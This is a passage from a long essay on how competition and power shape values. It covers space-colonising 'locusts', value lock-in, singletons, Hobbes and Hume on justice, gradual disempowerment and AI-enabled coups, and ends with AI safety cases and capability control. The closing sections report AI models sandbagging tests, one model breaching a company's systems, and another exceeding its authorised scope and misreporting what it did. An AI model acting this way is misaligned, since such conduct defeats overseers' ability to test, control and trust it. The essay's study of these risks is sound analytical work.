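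Selection needs many generations to have this effect. If two kinds of colonist start in equal numbers and one increases 2% faster per generation, the slower kind still makes up 45% of the total after ten generations, but only 0.005% after 500. Sandberg points out that Hanson's colonists make short trips and so pass through many generations. Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong had previously described probes that fly directly to distant galaxies. This would take few generations, so selection would have much less effect. The influence of competition on values therefore depends partly on physical facts about dust, shielding and engines, which determine how far a probe can travel in one trip.

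Even in Hanson's model, competition at the frontier doesn't decide everything. Most settled space eventually lies far behind the frontier. A colony there can leave a few settlers behind with little effect on the seeds it sends out, so this space need not hold only wreckage and empty colonies. Hanson assumes that invading even a moderately developed star system would use more resources than it gained, so the first settlers to stay could keep what they had. He calls their strategies "somewhat arbitrary" because selection at the frontier has little effect on them. Values could therefore matter a great deal where most of the resources are.

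Hanson gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5% of our descendants in a million years, but he doesn't claim that any of this is likely. His model is most useful for showing which conditions allow competition to override what individual agents want.

### Copying a winning strategy

An agent might avoid losing to its rivals by competing as they do and using what it wins for its own purposes. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Paul Christiano, 2019) examines a version of this idea. Suppose AI systems with goals that people don't share control 1% of the world's resources, and people control the rest. One might hope that people would eventually decide how to use 99% of the universe.

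Christiano credits this argument to Jessica Taylor. If people have 99% of the resources and AI systems have the other 1%, the people can be divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI systems. If every group is also as good at gaining influence as the AI systems are, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much influence as the AI systems, and the 99 groups together should end up with 99%.

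The strategy-stealing assumption is that good values don't put an agent at a competitive disadvantage, because it can use any strategy its rivals use. Carlsmith illustrates it with a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, and a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible. Both need the same ships, fuel and factories, so either can copy the other's way of getting them. He thinks the assumption may well be false, because some values make it harder to win.

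- Moral rules. An agent that refuses to lie or steal has fewer strategies to choose from. It may also reject a strategy because it would cause suffering.
- People to protect. An agent that cares about humans has to keep fragile bodies safe, and its enemies can threaten them.
- Careful succession. An agent that doesn't mind what its successors want can save the cost of checking them.
- Reflection. Agents that stop to ask whether a plan is wise may lose to those that don't, even if the reckless agents would have regretted the plan on reflection.
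- Persuasion. Some values may simply be easier to talk others into.

Carlsmith's hardest case is an agent he calls a locust, which wants only to consume resources and expand as fast as possible. A locust might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A paperclip maximiser would rather turn those resources into paperclips, so it could agree with its rivals to slow down. The locust has no reason to agree, because it values the consumption itself.

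Carlsmith acknowledges that this example is partly artificial, because he chose a rival that enjoys exactly what others want to avoid. We should expect some possible set of values to have an advantage over good ones, and perhaps nobody will ever create a locust. But even without full locusts, an agent that begins to value growth for its own sake, and not only for what growth can provide, may gain a small advantage over one that doesn't, and competition could then gradually push values in that direction.

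But competition may not favour a single set of values. Carlsmith points out that a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land, and that three strategies can form a cycle in which each beats the next. So which values survive may depend on who meets whom, and where. A future full of locusts might not be worthless, since building spaceships takes intelligence, and consciousness may accompany intelligence. Carlsmith treats this as an open question, but he thinks unlimited competition could plausibly be very bad, and that this is reason enough not to simply allow it.

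### What does it cost to take values along?

Carl Shulman has argued that locusts would have almost no advantage in settling the universe. Any probe has to carry engines, factories, navigation data and software. Adding an instruction to create happy lives once the race is over might increase the data by one part in a billion and slow the probe by one part in a trillion. When the locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, probes with the instruction would be a hundredth of a light year behind.

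In an infinite universe, even a tiny difference in speed would eventually let the faster probe overtake the slower one. If one probe travels slower than another by a fraction *ε*, and both move at close to the speed of light, the slower one loses a one-year head start after about 1/*ε* light years. For a difference of one part in a trillion, that distance is a trillion light years, about 60 times the radius of the region that anyone could still reach. For a difference of 1%, it is only 100 light years.

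Shulman's conclusion therefore depends on what causes the difference in speed. He estimates that carrying an extra instruction slows a probe by one part in a trillion. Carlsmith's 1% is an illustrative figure for the speed gained by burning a galaxy's resources. Shulman replies that agents with other goals could burn resources too, as long as they gained more than they used up, and would stop as the universe filled and left less to gain. This takes foresight and self-control, which designers could build into their probes. Locusts would then have an advantage only when burning resources used up more than it gained.

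Physics also limits the locusts' advantage. A probe already travelling at 99.5% of the speed of light can't gain more than about 0.5% in speed, however much energy someone uses to push it. Collisions with dust and gas may impose a lower speed limit on everyone. Sandberg finds that expanding at the highest feasible speeds would take only a tiny fraction of the resources within reach. But a 0.5% advantage would still overcome a one-year head start within 200 light years. Shulman's argument is therefore strongest if the rivals all reach the same speed limit.

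Below that limit, resources and planning could matter more than values. Sandberg shows that if two groups start from the same place at the same time, the one with more resources can send the same probes to the same destinations at higher speeds and arrive first everywhere. A group with fewer resources could still win by surprise.

In one of his examples, the richer group spends most of its solar system's resources on reaching a star 200 light years away and arrives after 240 years. The poorer group can reach only 55% of the speed of light, so a direct flight would take 361 years. But if it first settles nearby systems and uses their resources for a faster launch, it can arrive in 214 years. The richer group could have done the same and won. Either group could use this strategy, whatever it wanted the star for.

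The winner also has to keep what it wins. Sandberg assumes that it can, because a defender could destroy its resources rather than surrender them, leaving the invader worse off. This threat deters only an invader that wants to use the resources, and a locust might be happy to see them destroyed. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk puts the chance that defenders will have the advantage in space at perhaps 80%, and so estimates that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's expected value. Carlsmith is surprised at how confident people are about this. Nobody has ever fought a war between stars, so the 80% is a guess, and the estimated loss depends on it.

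### Could values stay fixed for billions of years?

Shulman's patient travellers must also have the same goals when they arrive as when they set out. Living things change as they accumulate mutations, and so do human societies as children disagree with their parents. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, argue that advanced AI would make it possible to preserve detailed descriptions of values perfectly and build institutions that would pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

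Preserving the description is the easier part, because computers can compare copies and correct errors. Suppose a description is a billion bits long, and each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping each year. With a single copy, about a thousand bits would flip in the first year. With seven independent copies and a yearly check that restores each bit to the majority value, an error survives only if at least four copies of the same bit flip in the same year. The chance of even one such error in a billion years is about one in 30,000.

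A perfect copy of a text, such as a constitution, doesn't settle how to apply it. *AGI and lock-in*, a forum version of the same report, proposes preserving whole minds as well, either as simulations of human brains or as AI systems built for the purpose. Later generations could ask these minds to judge situations nobody had foreseen. This is a reasonable answer to the problem of interpretation, but someone still has to act on the judgments, and a successor that no longer cared could ignore them.

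Nobody has tested an institution over anything like these periods. Holden Karnofsky argues that this may be the most important century in history, but he treats lock-in as one of the weakest points of his case in *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*. Shulman helped write both the argument about space and the argument about stable values, so they are not independent judgments.

Keeping values fixed probably takes the most effort while technology is changing quickly. An agent that redesigns itself every year has to check that each new version keeps its values, and a careless rival can get ahead by skipping the checks. At technological maturity, few improvements would be left, so checking would take little effort. If so, competition would affect values most before that point, and the values that survived might then last for a very long time.

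### One ruler, a few powers or many

The amount of competition depends on how agents are organised. A singleton, with no rival able to oppose it, could suppress competition altogether. A few powers could agree to limit it, or many agents could compete without common rules.

| Arrangement | Whose values decide | What remains outside anyone's control | Physical facts that favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
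| Singleton | The ruler's, whether that is a person, a government or a machine | Laws of nature, distant events, and unplanned changes in the ruler's own goals | Short distances, and technology that lets a leader pull away before others can respond |
| A few powers bound by agreement | A compromise that reflects what each could get without it | Hidden cheating, newcomers, and agents that prefer conflict | Activities that are easy to observe, cheap defence, and short delays |
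| Open competition | Nobody's overall, though values that spread well have more influence | The overall result | Long delays, cheap departures, and no decisive advantage for the leader |

Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, examines how physical limits affect the likelihood of a singleton. To become one, an AI would need an effective response to every move its rivals could make. Being somewhat more intelligent wouldn't be enough, because the computing power needed to predict others often grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If looking one move further ahead takes ten times as much computing power, an agent with a thousand times its rival's computing power can look only three moves further ahead.

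Takahashi recognises that luck could still produce a singleton, since an agent that gained a large temporary lead might make it permanent before the others caught up. How long this takes depends partly on the speed of experiments and construction, so bottlenecks there slow the leader and give its rivals time to respond.

Distance makes a singleton harder to maintain. A signal can cross the Earth in less than a tenth of a second, so communication delay would barely affect a ruler of one planet. A signal to Mars can take over 20 minutes, and one to the nearest star takes more than four years. A ruler could send copies of itself to act locally, but the copies would have to agree with one another. Takahashi cites a theorem from computer science that no procedure can guarantee that separate computers will reach agreement in a finite time if even one of them may fail. The theorem assumes that messages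 can be delayed without limit. Engineers usually get computers to agree by waiting, but waiting would prevent a ruler from responding quickly.

A singleton spread across many stars would therefore have to let its parts act on their own, and it would remain a single agent only if they kept the same goals. Finnveden and colleagues describe methods for preserving values, which could make this possible. Without these or similar methods, a singleton might gradually split into a few powers or many.

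Enforcing an agreement involves the same delays. Suppose a colony breaks a treaty that limits growth, and the other parties are 50 light years away. The news takes 50 years to reach them, and their fleet takes at least 50 more to reach the colony. If the colony's industry doubles every ten years, it will be about a thousand times larger by the time the fleet arrives.

Catching colonists at Hanson's frontier would be harder still, because they already travel as fast as they can without dying out. Pursuers could go faster only by losing some of their ships at each stop. A fleet of 1,000 ships that lost half at each stop would be down to one after ten stops. In a 1998 email about his model, Hanson estimated that the resources needed to catch colonists who had got ahead would grow roughly exponentially with their lead.

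Enforcers could avoid the chase by travelling with the colonists. Every probe might carry software that upheld the treaty, for example, and that refused to launch new probes without it. This would bind only the parties that had agreed to it, and it would work only if they could check each other's probes before departure. (What the weaker parties could demand in return would depend on how much the stronger ones needed them.)

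Hanson thinks the crucial period for coordination begins when competitive travel between stars first becomes possible. While the home system is still growing and inventing rapidly, it can send richer and more advanced missions to overtake anyone who leaves without permission. It loses this advantage once its growth slows. If enough colonists with different values then get far enough away, the home system can no longer coordinate them with threats or rewards.

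Preventing such a race is also dangerous. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require a good deal of control over competition, at least to restrain locusts. But an authority strong enough to stop anyone from creating a locust could also become a tyranny or end learning and experiment. He warns that people who favour more control tend to imagine the kind they prefer, and they may get a different kind.

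Such an authority would have to make its rules early. Sandberg expects coordination to become impossible to enforce over large distances, and warns that bad rules, or none, could cause enormous waste once settlers are out of contact. Whoever controlled the first launches could therefore have more influence over distant galaxies than later generations at home, even if those generations had much better technology.

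## What happens to restraints that rest on the powerful needing others?

An agent with no equal may still need other people. Suppose the village's pumps can shift the river by 20 marks but need 40 people to work them, each contributing half a mark. In a dry year the river would stand at 10 without pumping, and the barge owners on the council want it at 20. The pump hands live on the flood plain and want it lower. If they all walk out, the river stays at 10, which gives the council a reason to bargain with them. If only half walk out, the rest can still raise the river by 10 marks, to the level the council wants.

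Now suppose the council buys some automatic pumps. If these can raise the river by 4 marks on their own, a complete walkout leaves it at 14. If they can raise it by 10, a complete walkout makes no difference. The pump hands lose all their influence once machines can do half the work, even though half the jobs still exist. Needing the pump hands was enough to restrain the council, even if it never cared about them.

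Several philosophers have argued that much of law and morality depends on facts of this kind.

### Hobbes and the strength of the weakest

Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), argues that people are by nature roughly equal. Some are stronger or cleverer than others, but "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. Anyone can therefore hope to take what others have, and everyone has a reason to attack first. Without a common power to keep order, nobody is safe for long, however strong. So each person has reason to seek peace, and to give up the right to take whatever they like if others will do the same.

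In this argument, even the strongest accept limits because they can't be sure of winning. In a later chapter, *Of the Kingdome of God by Nature*, Hobbes considers someone who could be sure. He holds that everyone originally had a right to rule everyone else, and set it aside because nobody could enforce it. If one man had held irresistible power, he would have had no reason not to rule the others "according to his own discretion". Hobbes uses this to explain God's authority, which he derives from God's power rather than from people's gratitude for having been created.

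Irresistible power is hard to attain, because a ruler ten times as strong as any subject could still lose to eleven of them together, and every human ruler has to sleep. But technology could make a ruler irresistible without making the ruler physically stronger. Surveillance that exposed every plot and broke up every alliance would remove both of the methods by which Hobbes says the weak can overcome the strong.

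### Hume and the creatures who cannot resist

David Hume argued in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) that justice exists because it is useful. To show this, he imagined conditions in which it would have no use. If nature gave everyone more than they could want, nobody would bother to claim property, just as nobody claims to own the air. After a shipwreck, people grab whatever might save them, no matter who owned it. Justice would also be unnecessary if everyone cared about other people's interests as much as their own.

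Greater capability could make many goods so abundant that rules of property would serve no purpose, although people would still compete for positional goods. But Hume named another condition for such rules, a rough equality of power, which has darker implications. *Hume on Resentment* (1980) explains that he added it in the *Enquiry*, after listing only moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness in the *Treatise*.

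Hume imagined rational creatures living among people but so weak in body and mind that they could never resist, or "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thought people would have a duty of humanity to treat these creatures gently but would owe them no justice, so only compassion would protect them. The creatures could own nothing, because they would keep their possessions only as long as people let them.

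Hume's examples suggest that compassion would not reliably restrain the powerful. He thought that animals were plainly in this position, and that Europeans' superiority over American Indians had tempted them to imagine that the Indians were too. The Europeans then threw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity", often abandoning the gentle treatment Hume recommended as well as justice.

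Hume also imagined people who could each survive and reproduce without anyone's help. He thought such people would be as incapable of justice as of conversation. A ruler with an automated economy and army would combine both cases, needing nobody and facing people who could not fight back.

### Hart's five facts

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gives a more cautious version in *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He observes that most people want to go on living. Given this aim, a few obvious facts about people and their surroundings give any society reasons to have certain rules, which Hart calls the minimum content of natural law. He stresses that these facts could have been different and might one day change.

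| Fact | What it gives people a reason to have | If the fact ceased to hold |
|---|---|---|
| People can easily hurt one another | Rules against killing and injury | The most obvious reason for these rules would disappear |
| Nobody can dominate the rest alone for long | Mutual restraint and compromise | The strongest could do well without compromising |
| People are only moderately unselfish | Rules that limit aggression | Angels would not need the rules, and devils would not keep them |
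| Food, clothing and shelter are scarce | Some form of property | Nobody would need to own whatever had become unlimited |
| People's understanding and willpower are limited | Organised punishment | People who always kept to their long-term interests would need less of it |

Hart treats these facts as reasons for having rules, so if one stopped being true, one reason for a rule would disappear but others might remain. People who could no longer injure one another might keep a law against trying. Hart also points out that states are not approximately equal in power, which helps explain why international law differs so much from the law within a country. Weak states survive next to strong ones, but alliances and the losses war brings may explain this just as well as law does.

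Hart also recognises that a legal system doesn't have to serve everyone. It needs willing cooperation from only some people, who can then use it to hold down the rest. How large this ruling group has to be depends on its means of coercion, its discipline, and how easily its subjects can organise. Law could therefore still exist if machines enforced the rules, but it would need fewer people's cooperation and so would have to benefit fewer people.

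### Does justice depend on the power to retaliate?

Many philosophers reject the idea that people owe justice only to those who can retaliate or contribute. Allen Buchanan argues in *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice* (1990) that people have basic rights because of their own needs and capacities, whatever they can offer or threaten. Martha Nussbaum objects in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that Hume's requirement of rough equality excludes animals and people with severe disabilities. A newborn can't make anyone feel the effects of its resentment, but few people would conclude that it has no rights.

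Buchanan also observes that whether someone can contribute depends partly on how others have organised work. Someone who can't read may be a fully productive farmer but unemployable in an office. By the same reasoning, rulers who automated everyone's job would have made people unable to contribute, and it would be strange if this cancelled what the rulers owed them.

Buchanan and Nussbaum are convincing about what the powerful owe to others. But Hobbes and Hume also explain why selfish people behave justly, and that explanation does depend on power. A ruler who no longer has a selfish reason to behave justly will do so only if some other motive is strong enough.

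Existing societies provide mixed evidence about whether motives other than need restrain the powerful. They protect babies and many people who can never work, but most of these people have relatives and fellow citizens who can vote, sue or protest for them. Farm animals have a few human defenders and no power of their own. Many countries have laws against cruelty to them, but people kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food.

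### Workers, soldiers and officials

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply this kind of reasoning to modern states in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Every government so far has needed people to produce wealth, pay taxes, fight and staff its offices. Even dictators have therefore had some reason to keep many of their subjects healthy, educated and fairly content. The paper cites the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive as they came to rely on their people for money and soldiers. It also mentions South Korea and Taiwan, which became democracies about two generations after their autocratic governments invested in education.

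Kulveit and colleagues think that governments' reliance on their citizens may do more than elections to make them serve people. This reliance is easy to overlook because every society has had it. They argue that AI could gradually remove it without anyone intending to. A tax office saves money by replacing clerks with AI, an army gains an advantage over its rivals by replacing soldiers, and each replacement makes the government slightly less dependent on its citizens.

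*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) focuses on investment. Suppose a year of schooling costs a state $15,000 and raises the pupil's earnings by $3,000 a year for 40 years. At a tax rate of 30%, the state collects an extra $36,000. If competition from AI reduces the gain to $1,000 a year, the state collects only $12,000 and loses money. Parents may still want human teachers for their children, but a government interested only in revenue would stop paying for them.

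In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider a much faster change, in which one person or a small group seizes power. People planning a coup have always needed helpers, who may refuse or reveal the plot. The report describes three ways AI could solve this problem for them. A head of state might deploy military and government AI systems that obey only that leader. Someone might secretly build loyalty to themselves into systems that other people then use. Or a few people might have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion and cyberattacks.

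| What the powerful have needed | What could replace it | Restraint that weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Workers and taxpayers | AI labour, and taxes on the companies that own it | Reasons to educate people and give them a say |
| Soldiers and police | Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance | Disobedience, mutiny and the threat of revolt |
| Officials and judges | AI that drafts, interprets and applies rules | Human discretion, and the chance that someone objects |
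| Fellow conspirators | AI loyal to one person or a small group | The risk that a helper refuses or informs |

The three works disagree about who would end up in control. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, whoever commands the machines does. Drago and Laine expect the companies and governments that own the machines to have control, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues think that even politicians might gradually lose control, because they would rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and what the existing laws mean.

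Soldiers' refusal to obey can help defeat a coup. In August 1991, hardliners who had seized power in Moscow wanted elite troops to storm the Russian parliament building. The troops didn't attack, and the coup collapsed within three days. But in Beijing in 1989, a general who refused to lead his army against the protesters lost his command and went to prison, and the same army helped clear the streets under other officers. Refusal restrains a ruler only if enough people refuse and the ruler can't replace them. Coups have sometimes succeeded with a few battalions while the rest of the army stood aside, so a plotter might need to automate only a small part of an army.

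Being useful doesn't guarantee good treatment. After the Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people, landowners badly needed workers. Wages rose in much of western Europe, but over the following centuries landowners in the east forced peasants into serfdom. Slave owners needed their slaves too. Usefulness protects people only when they can withhold their work, so losing a job matters most politically to people who were free to leave it.

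### What oil-rich states show

No state has automated its workforce and army, so the closest evidence comes from *rentier states*, which get much of their revenue from oil or minerals. They therefore need their citizens less as taxpayers. They also tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies, a pattern known as the resource curse.

Drago and Laine cite the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where 73.5% of people were living on less than $2.15 a day in 2024 despite an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals. This is weak evidence for their theory, because a government earns nothing from minerals still in the ground, and the country's long wars would have made its people poor anyway.

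A better comparison, from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, is between Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both were very poor around 1970, and both later received slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and a small circle around the president kept most of the money.

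Neither government needed its citizens' taxes, so something else must explain the difference. Eibl and Hertog argue that oil-rich rulers provide generous welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt. This supports the idea that rulers look after people they have reason to fear. It also suggests that the threat of revolt can still restrain rulers who don't need tax revenue. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones to weaken that threat too.

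Statistical studies disagree about whether oil harms democracy. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic. But countries differ in many other ways, so Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) compared each country with its own past, using records going back as far as 1800. They found no general tendency for oil or minerals to make countries more autocratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the effect appears only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies. This fits the theory, since oil money can't free a government from needing its taxpayers if a foreign company keeps most of it. However, a pattern researchers find by dividing the data into periods is less secure than one they predicted in advance.

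Existing institutions also seem to matter. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already highly democratic did not. Norway gets about 30% of its government revenue from oil and remains one of the world's strongest democracies.

Oil states are an imperfect guide to AI, whose effect could be larger or smaller than oil's. Oil replaces taxpayers, but rulers of oil states still need soldiers, police and officials, so AI could have a larger effect. Oil can also run out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries. On the other hand, many oil states were poor and autocratic before they found oil. If AI first replaces workers in rich democracies, Norway may be the more relevant example.

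### Can institutions outlast the need that produced them?

The critics' main reply is that rights and institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. Norway is evidence for this, and so is the treatment of retired people. Most retired people no longer work and few could fight, but governments pay them pensions and protect their savings. This second example is less clear than it looks, however, because retired people vote in large numbers and younger workers expect to retire one day.

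Voting may already have outlasted one of the original reasons for it. The political scientist Adam Przeworski argued in 1999 that an election gives each side a rough idea of who would win a fight, so the losers can accept defeat without fighting. This worked best when an army's strength depended mostly on its size. Przeworski recognised that modern weapons had weakened the link between votes and military strength, but elections continued. He thought rulers could still learn from them who might rebel, and over what. This reason for elections would also disappear if rebellion became hopeless. Democracy might then depend on habit, belief in its value, and officials or machines that obeyed the result.

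In his 2009 blog post *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson makes a similar case for property. He argues that people should care more about sharing laws with future robots than about sharing values. If robots used the same legal system to keep the peace among themselves, they would have a reason not to undermine it by robbing humans.

The main difficulty is that powerful groups can respect each other's property without respecting anyone else's. European colonists enforced land titles among themselves while taking land from the Indians Hume used as his example. Hanson's argument works best when it is hard to separate one group's property from another's. A rule that cancelled only the shares of people without jobs would be easy to write, but it might alarm other shareholders who thought they could be next.

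Widespread ownership could replace a lot of wage income. Norway has invested its oil money in a fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per citizen. Spending 3% of this a year would provide each citizen with about $9,000, even if nobody worked.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one institution to repair another can shift the problem from one to the other. If a state taxes AI companies and gives the money to citizens who have no other income, those citizens depend on a state that no longer needs them economically. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that markets, governments and culture will keep each other in check. Governments can regulate companies, for example, but tobacco companies spent decades using their money to influence governments and public opinion.

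Another reply is that looking after people could become very cheap relative to world output. Giving everyone on Earth $10 a day would cost about $30 trillion a year, roughly a quarter of present output. If output grew a hundredfold and prices stayed the same, it would cost about a quarter of 1%, so rulers would have to be only slightly generous. Prices might rise, because AI companies would also want land, energy and raw materials, but even a cost several times higher would be a small share of output.

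*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress would continue uninterrupted while people lose power. If millions of people lost their jobs while governments still relied on human soldiers and voters, strikes, elections or revolts might interrupt that progress. People would therefore have a better chance of securing ownership and legal rights early on than after machines had replaced the last soldiers.

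These replies make it plausible that people could live well after the powerful stopped needing them. But legal rights that nobody can enforce against a ruler last only as long as the ruler chooses to respect them. Generosity that requires little sacrifice also lasts only as long as the ruler chooses to continue it.

### Pettit on living at someone's mercy

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that people in this situation are not free, even if nobody ever harms them. In his account, one agent *dominates* another if it can interfere in the other's choices without having to consider the other's interests. His standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give a cruel order, but he could give one tomorrow, and the slave could do nothing about it.

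Many philosophers have instead thought of freedom as the absence of interference, which would make the lucky slave almost as free as anyone else. Pettit replies that domination affects people even when nobody interferes. The slave has reason to watch the master's moods, flatter him and keep unwelcome opinions private. Pettit's *On the People's Terms* (2012) proposes an "eyeball test", by which free people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference.

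Matthew Kramer disagrees. He imagines a gentle giant who lives near a village and could easily subdue it, but who has no wish to and keeps to himself. Kramer thinks the villagers' freedom depends on how likely the giant is to interfere. If this is extremely unlikely, his strength alone takes away very little of their freedom. Pettit replies that slaves can also make interference less likely by flattering their masters, and it seems wrong to say that this makes them free.

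Thomas Simpson argued in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that nobody can be completely free from domination, because a large enough group of people could always overpower the rest if it chose to. This is a good reason to treat domination as a matter of degree. A hostile majority has to form, and its members have to trust one another and act together, which gives others a chance to resist, while a ruler with an automated army would only have to give an order.

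Even if Kramer is right, the giant may not stay gentle. If each ruler independently has a 95% chance of being kind, the chance that ten in a row will all be kind is only about 60%. The methods for preserving values that Finnveden and colleagues describe might keep one kind ruler in charge permanently, but they would preserve that ruler's mistakes too. When a ruler needs people's cooperation, their refusal can force it to reconsider a mistake, but a ruler that needs nobody may not even find out that they object.

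Good values in the powerful would help people a great deal, but wouldn't protect them if those values were mistaken or changed. Suppose two valleys have strong automatic pumps, and in a dry year the river in each stands at 12 marks, low enough for the farmers. In one valley, the council keeps the river at 12 because it likes the farmers. In the other, the pumps can't raise the river above 12 without a key that the farmers hold. If barge owners who want 20 marks take over both councils, the river will rise to 20 in the first valley and stay at 12 in the second. The key will protect the farmers as long as the council can't copy it, take it or build pumps that don't need one.

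## How can a system be governed once it is able to do what it should not?

The farmers in one valley depend on the council's good intentions, while those in the other hold a key. Bostrom made the same distinction for machines in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book about AI far more intelligent than people. *Motivation selection* shapes what a system wants to do, and *capability control* limits what it can do.

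He described four ways to control a system's capability. People can confine it to a box with few connections to the world, make cooperation serve its own goals, deliberately weaken it with slow hardware or little information, or set tripwires that shut it down when it does something suspicious. He also described four ways to select its motives. People can write down its rules or goals directly, give it only modest ambitions, have it work out what people would want if they thought carefully, or start from a mind that already has decent motives and make it more intelligent.

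A perfectly sealed box would be safe but useless, since a system can help people only by affecting something outside the box. Bostrom therefore considered capability control a temporary aid while people learned to get the motives right. A system with good motives would need no box, but a mistake in a system's motives might stay hidden until the system had enough power to act on them. If the orthogonality thesis is true, greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily correct the mistake.

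### Four arguments for safety

Companies in some dangerous industries have to write a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument an AI developer could use, and orders them by how powerful the AI is.

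- Inability. The system couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- Control. It couldn't cause one given the restraints around it, such as monitoring and restricted access.
- Trustworthiness. It could cause great harm, but it behaves well anyway.
- Deference. Credible AI advisers judge that the system is safe.

The river shows why the inability argument weakens. Suppose the river stands at 10 marks in a dry year and 14 in a wet one, and the farmers' houses flood when it rises above 16. Pumps that can raise the river by two marks can't flood the houses in either year. Pumps that can raise it by six are harmless in a dry year but could flood the houses in a wet one, so an engineer who tested them only in a dry year would wrongly conclude that the village couldn't flood anyone. If the pumps can raise the river by 20 marks, the houses are safe only if something restrains the council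 or the council doesn't want to flood them.

AI testers can make the engineer's mistake too, because what a model can do depends on its tools, its instructions and how long it has to work. A model that fails a test may succeed when someone gives it better software. A claim of *inability*, in Clymer and colleagues' sense, has to hold in every realistic setting, and each improvement in tools adds new settings.

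*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would start with inability arguments, because methods for testing capability were relatively well established. It also predicted that these arguments would stop working if models kept improving, and warned that developers had no established methods for supporting the other three kinds of argument.

Another weakness of inability arguments is that a capability test works only if the model tries its best. Researchers call it *sandbagging* when a model deliberately does badly on a test. If a model might be sandbagging, we need some reason to trust it before its failures can show that it is incapable.

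Arguments that a system is trustworthy can themselves depend on what it is unable to do. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 combined evidence that the model was well aligned, meaning it acted as its developers intended, with a claim that it was unable to undermine the tests of its alignment. Anthropic made this claim partly because the model had limited reliability on complex tasks. That reasoning was sound for Opus 4.6, but it becomes weaker as models become more reliable.

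### How developers' arguments changed

OpenAI and Anthropic both planned for the point when they could no longer argue that a model was safe because it was unable to cause serious harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) set two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI would not release a model at the High level until it had sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model at the Critical level would also need safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI planned to release it. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of companies' 2025 policies, Anthropic planned to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks from models that pursue the wrong goals.

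OpenAI released its first model with High cybersecurity capability in February 2026. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in a coming model, Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published on 1 September, concluded that the model had reached the Critical level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

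OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. The company could no longer argue that the model was unable to cause severe harm in cybersecurity, so it relied on control and trustworthiness. It had trained Astra to refuse harmful requests and stay within its instructions, limited access to the model's most advanced cyber capabilities, and added monitors that could stop the model.

These safeguards had to cover both misuse of Astra by people and unauthorised actions by the model itself. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) recounts how another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks afterwards.

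A developer may need different safety arguments for different dangers from the same model. Suppose a model can help people make one kind of weapon but not a more destructive kind. Its developer can still use an inability argument for the more serious danger, but needs safeguards against the less serious one.

Anthropic's judgments about alignment have become slightly less reassuring. Its *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) rated the alignment risk as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. A month later, its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) relied partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already rated as very low risk. It reported that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new worrying tendencies. This comparison saves work, but any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5.

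In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on another Anthropic system card, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the risk keeps rising because capabilities are improving faster than alignment techniques. For example, if a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one but does three times as much damage when it does, the expected damage rises by 50%. Nobody has measured the rate of misbehavior or the damage per incident well enough to tell whether this is happening. Mowshowitz adds that the absence of a disaster so far is only modest evidence of safety.

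In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, the model also failed to report accurately what it had done. OpenAI had released the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, even though it was capable of severe harm, but withheld this one because of how it behaved.

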